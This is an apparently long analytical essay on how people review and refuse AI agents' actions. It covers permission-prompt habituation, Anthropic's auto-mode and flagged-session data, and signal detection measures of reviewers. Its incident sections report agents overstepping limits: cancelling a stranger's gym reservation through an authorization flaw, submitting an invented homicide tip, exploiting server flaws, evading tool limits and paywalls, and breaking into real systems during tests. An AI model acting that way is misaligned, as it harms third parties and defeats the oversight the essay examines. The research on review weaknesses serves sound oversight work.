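The researchers told the sorting program to form four groups, so the number is not a finding. The study had only 20 people, and another sample might produce different groups. The styles still show that people who rarely interrupt may want different things. A takeover user may want to complete the final steps personally, while a hands-off user is content to let the agent finish.

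Huq and colleagues also trained two models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. Training raised their accuracy by 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points, but both had started below 25%. The better model reached 85.3%. People intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so always predicting no intervention would have scored the same. The model correctly predicted eight of the 37 interventions and predicted eight others that didn't happen. Further training on one style of user improved predictions for hands-on and collaborative users, which suggests that knowing a user's style helps somewhat in predicting interventions, but the takeover group had too few interventions for a good test.

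Reviewers can differ in how many actions they withhold but agree on which to withhold first. A cautious reviewer may refuse twice as many actions as a relaxed one, yet both may be more likely to refuse the insurance than the ride. Fit, harm or responsibility could therefore still explain particular refusals, even when reviewers differ widely in how much they withhold.

### Letting people change the result

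Psychologists have studied a related reluctance called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015 for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform human judgment. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarizes a later review that lists five causes, including false expectations, weak incentives and a lack of perceived control.

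In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people and a new task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals for a bonus. Participants chose between a model's forecasts and their own judgment. Of those who had to use the forecasts unchanged if they chose the model, 51.1% chose it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles. Showing people how the model worked made no clear difference. Of those who saw an explanation, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not.

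Both groups had the same model and knew its average error, so doubt about its competence cannot by itself explain the 23-point difference. But because adjusting a forecast also lets people correct the mistakes they expect, the experiment cannot separate a wish for control from a wish to fix errors.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found no aversion to algorithms. Their 292 participants predicted students' math scores and could choose help from an algorithm or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. The earlier experiments had asked people to choose between an algorithm and their own judgment. People may therefore be reluctant to give up their own judgment without disliking algorithms in particular.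 Reviewers of AI agents often face a choice like the one in the earlier experiments, because the alternative to the agent is doing the work themselves.

Letting people make changes reduced error in one experiment and increased it in the other. In Bohlen and colleagues' study, people who could adjust the forecasts had an average error of 109.5 bicycles, compared with 128.3 for those who could not, mainly because more of them used the model. In Sele and Chugunova's study, it raised average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants changed 60% of the least accurate recommendations and 64% of the others, and their changes to the least accurate ones were smaller.

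Making a forecast doesn't involve spending money or sending anyone a message, so these results may not carry over fully to agents. They do suggest that people would let an agent write more of their emails if they could edit each one before it was sent. But reviewers who can correct any mistake may still leave the worst ones uncorrected, especially if, like Sele and Chugunova's participants, they never learn which of their earlier decisions were wrong.

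## How repetition and workload change what is refused

A reviewer who would refuse a dangerous command at the start of the day may approve it after dozens of harmless ones. Psychologists call this habituation, a loss of attention through repeated exposure. Coding agents make it more likely because they can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session, and nearly all their requests are routine.

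### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a test of how well people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

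143 testers refused the commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

With so many testers, chance could shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points. The set-up is a bigger concern, because the testers were not working on their own code and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result cannot show whether a few people are reliably careful or most people are careful now and then.

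The fall during a session is harder to interpret than the overall rate, because Anthropic does not say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared or how many testers encountered it after 50 prompts. If the timing was random, the fall probably shows the effect of a long session. But if the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who clicked fastest, they might have missed the command earlier too.

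Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published the result while announcing that automated review would become the default on most of its plans, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. Willison (2026), a developer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior. He wants more independent confirmation of the separate claim that automated review defeats attacks hidden in what an agent reads.

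The catch rate is very low even allowing for these doubts. If real stakes tripled it, reviewers would still approve about six in ten dangerous commands. But this rate describes typical reviewers in a long session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What Claude Code users approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same announcement. Anthropic had reported 93% earlier in 2026, so refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic does not explain the change. Users may have become less attentive, newer models may propose fewer bad commands, or different people may now see the prompts.

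A 97% approval rate could be consistent with careful review, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. The study of paid testers is more informative because Anthropic knew which command they should refuse. After 50 prompts, testers refused the dangerous command about 5% of the time, only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse commands in general. The two groups are different, but their similar refusal rates suggest that testers had almost stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones.

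Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. A plan also gives them more to disagree with because it describes the whole approach, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task, which is easier to see in a plan than in a single command. Many rejected plans were therefore probably safe but unsuitable.

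Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. Anthropic gives these figures, the first of them for June 2026:

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule that allows some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Used the mode that skips prompts, or chose "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts off | 25% of interactive sessions |

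Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it is unclear whether "users" here means all active users or only those who wrote rules. If it means all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one; otherwise, about a quarter of active users have a broad rule. The share of active users with rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

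A rule that allows Python is broad because Python can run any program, including one that deletes files or uploads passwords. A user who adds the rule after the thirtieth request to run a test is probably thinking only of tests. Salerno and colleagues heard from practitioners who had become less careful, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. They warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, rather than growing trust.

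*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Of these, 80 involved actions that users had set to run without asking. The paper attributes this choice to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have had to answer. The reports cannot show how risky the choice is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm.

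### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

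Anthropic believes that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Newcomers check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, designers should show people clearly what the agent is doing and give them a quick way to stop it. Turning prompts off would then be a considered choice, and people could still be in control of the agent without refusing any actions.

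A less favorable reading is that experienced users are tired of prompts and interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often than newcomers and let about 91% of turns run without interruption. If so, designers can learn little from automatic approval about which actions users consider acceptable, and agents need limits that work when nobody is watching.

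The reasons for interrupting fit the second reading somewhat better. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they responded to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Anthropic does not list preventing harm among the common reasons.

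*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also gives limited support to the idea of active monitoring, since the developers it studied did little of it in real time. But they configured agents before giving them a task and reviewed the results afterwards, so prompts were not their only safeguard.

Both figures may rise with experience for other reasons. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users see prompts partly because the product shows them by default. The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users, because the data on automatic approval covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or used it only occasionally would not be among them.

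Longer tasks also make approving each step less practical. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks on its API, but only 67% for complex ones. Claude made these estimates and tended to overstate human involvement, so the true figures may be lower.

Even attentive monitoring works only for actions slow enough to stop. A user can interrupt an agent that is rewriting the wrong part of a program, but PocketOS lost its production database and backups in nine seconds.

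### Habituation to browser and phone warnings

Researchers studied habituation to computer warnings long before agents began requesting permission. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned participants' brains and tracked their eyes while showing them security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and partly recovered between workdays. It declined much less when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

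In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their mobile devices saw warnings about the apps' permissions. By the end, people who saw the standard warnings heeded them substantially less often. Among those whose warnings changed in appearance, the decline was much slower, and most of the initial caution remained.

People who get used to a frequent, harmless notification can also pay less attention to a one-time security warning, depending partly on how similar the two look. This may have happened to Anthropic's testers, who saw the dangerous command in the same kind of prompt as routine commands.

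Repetition does not always lead people to approve. Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, analyzed 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome. When websites asked for permissions such as sending notifications or using the camera, people ignored 42.7% of the prompts, dismissed 33.9%, allowed 14.6% and denied 8.8%.

Chrome users can ignore a prompt and continue reading the page. A coding agent in manual mode usually waits until its user answers, and approving is the quickest way to get it working again. In both cases, people most often choose the response that lets them carry on. An agent that moved on to other work when nobody answered might therefore receive far fewer careless approvals, but it would leave some useful actions undone.

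Chrome users also still distinguish between requests, allowing at least two-thirds of camera requests but only 10% to 20% of notification requests. They allowed 27.4% of location requests if they had interacted with the page in the previous five seconds, and 9.0% if they had not. Harbach also surveyed 25,706 people just after they had responded to a prompt, and most gave at least one rational reason for their decision. A quick answer may therefore reflect either inattention or a settled preference, such as never wanting notifications.

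Google has responded by making notification prompts easier to ignore. *Lighter notification prompts on Android* (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026) announced in July that Chrome 155 would introduce a smaller prompt that does not block the page and eventually expires. It reports that people understood the new prompt about as well as the old one and found it less disruptive, but gives no figures. Google has also begun withdrawing permissions that people rarely use. According to Tech Newsday's *Google’s latest Chrome update blocks unwanted website notifications for users* (2025), the company found that people interact with fewer than 1% of browser notifications.

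### Growing trust or falling attention

If an agent keeps proposing good work, a sensible reviewer will check it less. To show that habituation caused the decline in checking, researchers have to rule out this earned trust, which is difficult in ordinary work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of code written by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The 400 reviewers each examined at least ten pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

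Approval of agents' pull requests rose between January and June 2025, while approval of human-written ones in the same repositories fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient toward everyone. The typical size of agents' pull requests did not change, so easier reviews are unlikely to explain the rise. Approval also rose as each reviewer gained experience, while the calendar date made little difference.

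Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change, so improvements in the agents' code could produce the same pattern. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the study has no measure of code quality.

Workload may also have contributed. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that reviewers were falling behind. A similar study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found a steady trend in approval rates but not the expected deterioration in the language of reviewers' comments. Together, the two studies show that reviewers approve more of agents' code as they gain experience, but not that they approve more bad code.

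### Why Yan's participants refused more

In Yan's experiment, people who saw an approval prompt for every action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

| | Yan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | US residents outside the software industry | Paid testers in a coding study |
| What they should have stopped | Seven unrequested actions, such as buying insurance | One clearly dangerous command |
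| How common it was | 7 of 18 prompts | One prompt per session |
| What the prompt showed | A plain-language description | A command |
| Personal loss from a mistake | None | None |
| Share refused | About 60% | 13.6% |

Stakes are unlikely to explain the gap, since neither group had anything of its own at risk. The number of prompts explains only part of it. Anthropic's testers refused just 17% even early in a session. In Yan's experiment, people who saw ten prompts refused slightly less overreach than those who saw 18.

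Rarity is a more promising explanation. Yan's participants saw an unrequested action in more than a third of their prompts, so they soon had reason to look for others. A tester in Anthropic's study who had approved 50 harmless commands had good reason to expect the next to be harmless too. Real use probably resembles Anthropic's study more closely in this respect, because most of what agents propose is routine.

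The wording also made Yan's prompts easier to judge. Anyone can understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but even a programmer may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of its 290 reports. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

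Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since reviewers approved far fewer forbidden requests when the prompt included more information. Technical difficulty should have mattered less in Anthropic's study if the commands were as clearly dangerous as the company says, but the company does not list the commands in its announcement.

The two groups also had different tasks. Yan's participants only had to supervise the agent, and the questions they answered beforehand had already made them think about permissions. Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study and did not know that their approvals mattered. People are more likely to read a prompt when answering prompts is their whole task than when they are trying to finish a program and may see the prompt as an obstacle.

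Finally, a refusal meant something different in each experiment. A participant who declined a $12 insurance policy may simply not have wanted it, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognize a danger. Yan's 60% therefore doesn't show that people would stop 60% of dangerous actions if the prompts were better written. The rarity of dangerous requests, the wording of the prompts and the competing task probably account for much of the gap between the results. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would need to show the same dangerous action in plain language or as a command, and vary how many harmless requests come before it.

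### Whether agents wear down their overseers

The studies so far concern attention during a session or over a few months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents also erodes the abilities people need to supervise them.

Their argument starts with the reviewer's workload. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging each action, following the agent's plan and anticipating side effects. The agent produces information faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests.

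Skills then decline through lack of practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with agents. A programmer who no longer writes code may become worse at noticing mistakes in an agent's code, while the remaining mistakes become harder to find.

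They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is even less reliable.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's testers and the research on warnings support the claim about attention. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI and automation, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in a deployed agent.

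Perhaps the best reply is that these problems come from asking people to approve every step, which is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Claude Code's figures support part of this reply. Its users approve 97% of individual prompts but reject 39% of plans, so they can still disagree with an agent and may just need to be asked less often, about decisions they can understand.

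Mitchell and colleagues answer a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user is expected to authorize a sequence of actions while it is running. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time. This answer partly counts against Anthropic's position too, because a person who intervenes only occasionally still has to understand what the agent is doing. Someone who rejects a plan for taking the wrong approach might still miss a dangerous step in it.

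The disagreement is narrower in practice, because Mitchell and colleagues also want to save reviewers' attention for decisions that need human judgment. They would set fixed limits on what an agent may do alone and group related changes for review. Such limits could reduce the workload considerably. Wang and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. If set up correctly, a sandbox also limits the damage a command can do, which a broad "always allow" rule does not.

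Mitchell and colleagues would add protections that don't depend on a tired reviewer noticing the problem, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, much as Anthropic did in its study. If a reviewer misses one, the employer could give them a rest. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against the reviewers they were meant to help.

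## Whether refusals fall on the actions that cause harm

An employer who plants an error knows which action reviewers should refuse. In ordinary use, nobody has a list of the actions that should be refused, so researchers have to find out separately which actions reviewers refuse and which cause harm.

To make a fair comparison, researchers need four figures for each kind of action: how often agents take it, how often it does harm, how severe the harm is, and how often reviewers refuse it. Suppose agents propose 1,000 emails, 10 of them harmful, and 1,000 deletions, 100 of them harmful, and reviewers refuse 100 of each. The refusal rate is 10% for both, although the deletions are ten times as likely to do harm. The overall rate also doesn't show whether reviewers refused the harmful actions, so researchers need separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless ones.

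Refusals also distort the record of harm, because an action that a reviewer stops does no damage and rarely appears in an incident report. If reviewers refused every dangerous purchase and approved every dangerous email, incident reports would make purchases look safe.

### What is known about each kind of action

The largest count of agents' actions comes from Anthropic's February 2026 analysis, which covered a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API. Claude judged each call from its context and rated 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way.

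At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 500 tool calls in a day would take about four irreversible actions. That rate doesn't measure harm, though. Emails to customers can't be unsent, but most are probably what the user wanted. And an agent that damages a database can cause hours of disruption even if somebody later restores it in full.

The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude tended to overstate human involvement. More than a quarter of the calls therefore probably had nobody who could refuse them, although some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

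Nearly half the calls in the sample were for software engineering, and agents that make many small calls count more than agents that finish in a few. Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes many of the riskiest actions were tests.

Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possibly substantial harm). Anthropic published average scores for a few groups of similar calls, and four of these groups match the kinds of action people are asked to approve. The table shows their average scores alongside the refusals of the 34 people in Yan's experiment who saw a prompt for every action. "No data" means that neither Anthropic's analyses nor public incident databases contain the information.

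| Kind of action | How often agents take it | How often it does harm | Estimated risk, 1 to 10 | How often people refused it when they had not requested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending messages | No data | No data | 1.7 for automatic meeting reminders | 79% for a public post, 12% for a call to the airport |
| Spending money | No data | No data | 2.2 for cryptocurrency trades | 65% for $12 insurance, 68% for a $25 lounge pass |
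| Deleting | No data | No data | No data | 65% for an old timesheet |
| Reading private data | No data | No data | 4.4 for patients' medical records | 65% for bank transactions, 65% for private messages |
| Changing systems | No data | No data | 3.6 for fixes to live web applications | No data |

Private data has the highest estimated risk of the four, yet people refused to let the agent read it about as often as they refused a $12 purchase. The last two columns support only loose comparisons because they describe different actions. For example, a meeting reminder is much less sensitive than a public post about the user's travels. Anthropic also listed these groups because their risk or autonomy was unusually high, so they may not be typical of their kind, and it treats the scores as comparative, not exact.

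OpenAI's tests of unauthorized transactions and messages provide the closest data for the harm column, but OpenAI designed them to provoke mistakes, and an unauthorized action can be harmless. The best figure on refusals of system changes is a stated preference from Salerno and colleagues' survey, in which 56% of practitioners said they would never grant an agent full control of the computer.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

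Anthropic has also compared harm under human and automated review. From May to June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, limited to accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

The first scale measured severity. A 0 meant a fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic needed both because a user may deliberately order a destructive action, and an agent that carries it out has not overreached.

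Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under automated review. Anthropic found that the share was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each type the pipeline flagged, or why it flagged them. The invented counts below show how much this matters.

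| | Manual approval | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Rate across all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

In this example, automated review looks better among flagged sessions but slightly worse overall. The ranking reverses if the pipeline flags automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen because automated review lets Claude work for longer, which gives the pipeline more to flag. But longer sessions also contain more actions that could go wrong, so a comparison per action might favor automated review even more strongly. None of these comparisons includes harm that the pipeline never flagged.

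Users were not randomly assigned to manual or automated review. Automated review became the default only in August, so in May and June it ran mostly for people or companies that had chosen it. They may have used it for routine work and kept manual approval for live systems. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if people reviewed just as well as the model.

Anthropic also doesn't give the sample size, so the 3.9-point gap could be due to chance. With 200 sessions of each type, its 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 8 points, but with 2,000 of each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A model graded the sessions, and it may miss the same kinds of leak as the model that reviewed the actions. Automated sessions would then appear to have fewer leaks than they did.

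Even a perfect version of this analysis would leave out refusals, because it counts only harmful actions that ran. Under manual approval, the user had presumably allowed most of these, either at a prompt or through a rule they had written. To learn whether users refuse the right actions, Anthropic would also have to grade the actions that users stopped. Automated review has the same gap. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that the automated reviewer had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Anthropic considers this evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions would have done harm.

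### Harms a reviewer would hardly have recognized

One action that Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked inside the company looked like ordinary administration. An employee had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role that gave full control of the entire account. A person who didn't know what that role allowed could easily have approved the action, since the request was genuine and only the scope of the permission was wrong.

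In August 2026 ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported a case in which an agent harmed a stranger. The security writer Schneier quotes the report in *AI Genie in the Wild*. A man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book him into gym classes in Melbourne. Within minutes the agent told him it could book classes several weeks ahead, well beyond the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations" and that it had tested this on the person in first place.

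Andrew asked the agent to put back the stranger it had deleted from the gym waitlist, and it replied that it couldn't, according to ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. The gym's software checked whether a customer could make a booking or join a waitlist but, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, didn't check whether a canceled booking belonged to the person canceling it.

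Andrew had asked a question, and the agent acted before he could refuse. A permission prompt might not have helped, because it could have identified the reservation to be cancelled only by a number, and Andrew might have taken it for one of his own. He also stood to gain from the cancellation, and the person who lost a place had no say. All seven unrequested actions in Yan's experiment used the user's own money, files, information or name, so the refusals there are weak evidence of how carefully people protect others.

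Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), responded by advising people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Most people would probably have considered a gym booking to be one. ASD also advised that a person should approve actions involving outside services or other users. This fits the case better, but it would help only if the approval prompt made clear that another customer was involved.

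Two months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of action on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The table lists these and the gym case, along with what a short permission prompt might have shown for each. The published accounts don't include any such prompts.

| Action | What a short prompt might show | What the reviewer would need to know |
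|---|---|---|
| Canceling a stranger's place at the gym | "Cancel reservation" and a number | Whose reservation it was |
| Submitting a false tip to the police | "Submit form" and a web address | That the agent had invented the text |
| Exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | A web request to that server | That the owner had not meant to allow the commands |
| Reaching data that required a token or a fee | "Download file" | That the agent had worked around a restriction |
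| Using a link-shortening service to avoid limits on its web tool | "Open link" and a short address | Where the link led, and that a limit applied |

In the last three cases, each request could look like normal browsing. It was improper because of a restriction the agent had encountered earlier, as with the invoice file in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. A reviewer who saw only the latest step would have little reason to refuse it.

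The police tip is different because anyone who read it in context could have seen the problem. On July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message and Anthropic's rules for the model. The rules prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

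These rules cover money, private data and destructive operations, which make up much of what people say they withhold. The harmful action was a message, a tip, which the rules didn't cover. Yan's participants refused a public post more often than any other unrequested action, so a person might well have stopped the tip if the prompt had shown its text. But the test was automated, and nobody was reviewing each step.

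The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective investigated it. Anthropic says all the cases it found in these four groups had minimal impact. Even so, it has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

### Which harms people hear about

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) and other outlets. If Anthropic had not searched its records, the tip would probably have remained one more piece of spam, and no incident database would contain it.

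A company with complete records can still miss serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude had broken into real systems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while collecting files for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

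The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first scan, but it can't be used to estimate a harm rate for agents in general. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests where Claude had been told to attack what it believed were simulated systems, and a wrong setting had connected it to the internet.

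People notice some harms much sooner than others. A company knows within minutes that its production database is gone, whereas a client may never learn that an agent revealed a confidential figure. Incident reports will therefore overstate how common deletions are compared with leaks. A designer who relied on the reports to judge frequency would require approval for deletions but not for messages.

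The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, lists each incident with the number of reports about it. One case in which Claude reportedly compromised a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test has 16 reports, while others have only one. These counts measure press coverage better than severity. Developers that publish their own failures will also appear more often, so a long list of incidents involving Claude partly reflects Anthropic's disclosures.

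Details can also change between accounts. In the gym case, Schneier quotes a figure of several weeks for how far ahead the agent could book, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says months beyond the normal limit. The OECD's incident monitor titles its AI-generated summary of the case *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), which a reader could take to mean that the stranger lost a confirmed class instead of a place on a waitlist.

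Incident databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. Before the gym case, few designers would have thought to test whether an agent asked to move its user up a waitlist would remove the person at the top. But the databases record only failures, so to calculate how often cancellations do harm, researchers would also need to know how many harmless cancellations agents make.

### General caution and good judgment

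A reviewer can stop many bad actions by being suspicious of everything or by being good at telling bad actions from good ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes the two by comparing the catch rate (the "hit rate") with the share of good actions that the reviewer refuses (the "false-alarm rate").

The theory assumes that each action raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who refuses when it passes a personal threshold. Good and bad actions each produce a bell-shaped spread of suspicion, with the bad ones higher on average. The distance between the two averages in standard deviations, written *d′* ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer tells good actions from bad ones. The threshold, *c*, measures general caution. A positive *c* means that the reviewer leans toward approving, and a negative *c* toward refusing.

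*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

In Yan's experiment, people who saw a prompt for every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the required ones. The z-scores of these rates are 0.243 and −1.563, which give a *d′* of 1.81 and a *c* of 0.66. Someone who refused 60% of all actions at random would stop about as much overreach, but would have a *d′* of 0.

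The participants could therefore tell required actions from overreaching ones fairly well, and they leaned toward approving. The table shows what would happen if they became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. It uses the 7 overreaching and 11 required actions in Yan's simulated day.

| Threshold | Overreach refused | Required actions refused | Overreach stopped, of 7 | Required actions lost, of 11 |
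|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 59.6% | 5.9% | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| No lean either way | 82% | 18% | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| More cautious | 90% | 30% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Very cautious | 95% | 44% | 6.7 | 4.8 |

Telling people to be careful would move them down this table. To refuse 90% of the overreach but only 5.9% of the required actions, they would need a *d′* of about 2.8. Clearer prompts might help raise *d′* by giving people more information to judge by.

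Participants reasonably leaned toward approval, since most of the 18 actions were required and refusing a ride could spoil the whole trip. Given the mix of actions, their threshold would be best for someone who considered wrongly blocking an action about twice as bad as wrongly allowing one. But participants did not know the mix, so they were probably not making that calculation.

The score also depends on which actions people see. Under automated review, people saw prompts for only three of the 11 required actions, but for all seven that overreached. Across the whole day, this group refused 53.9% of the overreach and 3.1% of the required actions, for a *d′* of 1.96. But all the refusals of required actions came from those three prompts, which people refused about 11% of the time. If we count only the actions people judged, *d′* falls to 1.31. The higher figure overstates how well people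 told the two kinds of action apart, because it includes eight easy cases that the model had already settled.

Another problem is that Yan's labels record whether the task required an action, not whether it does harm. Nearly everyone allowed the call to the airport, and each approval counts as a miss even though the call was almost certainly harmless. Excluding that call raises the hit rate to 67.6% and *d′* to 2.02. Other evidence suggests that *d′* is lower for actions that are actually dangerous. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Their false-alarm rate is unreported, but if it equaled the 3% of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse, their *d′* would be about 0.8.

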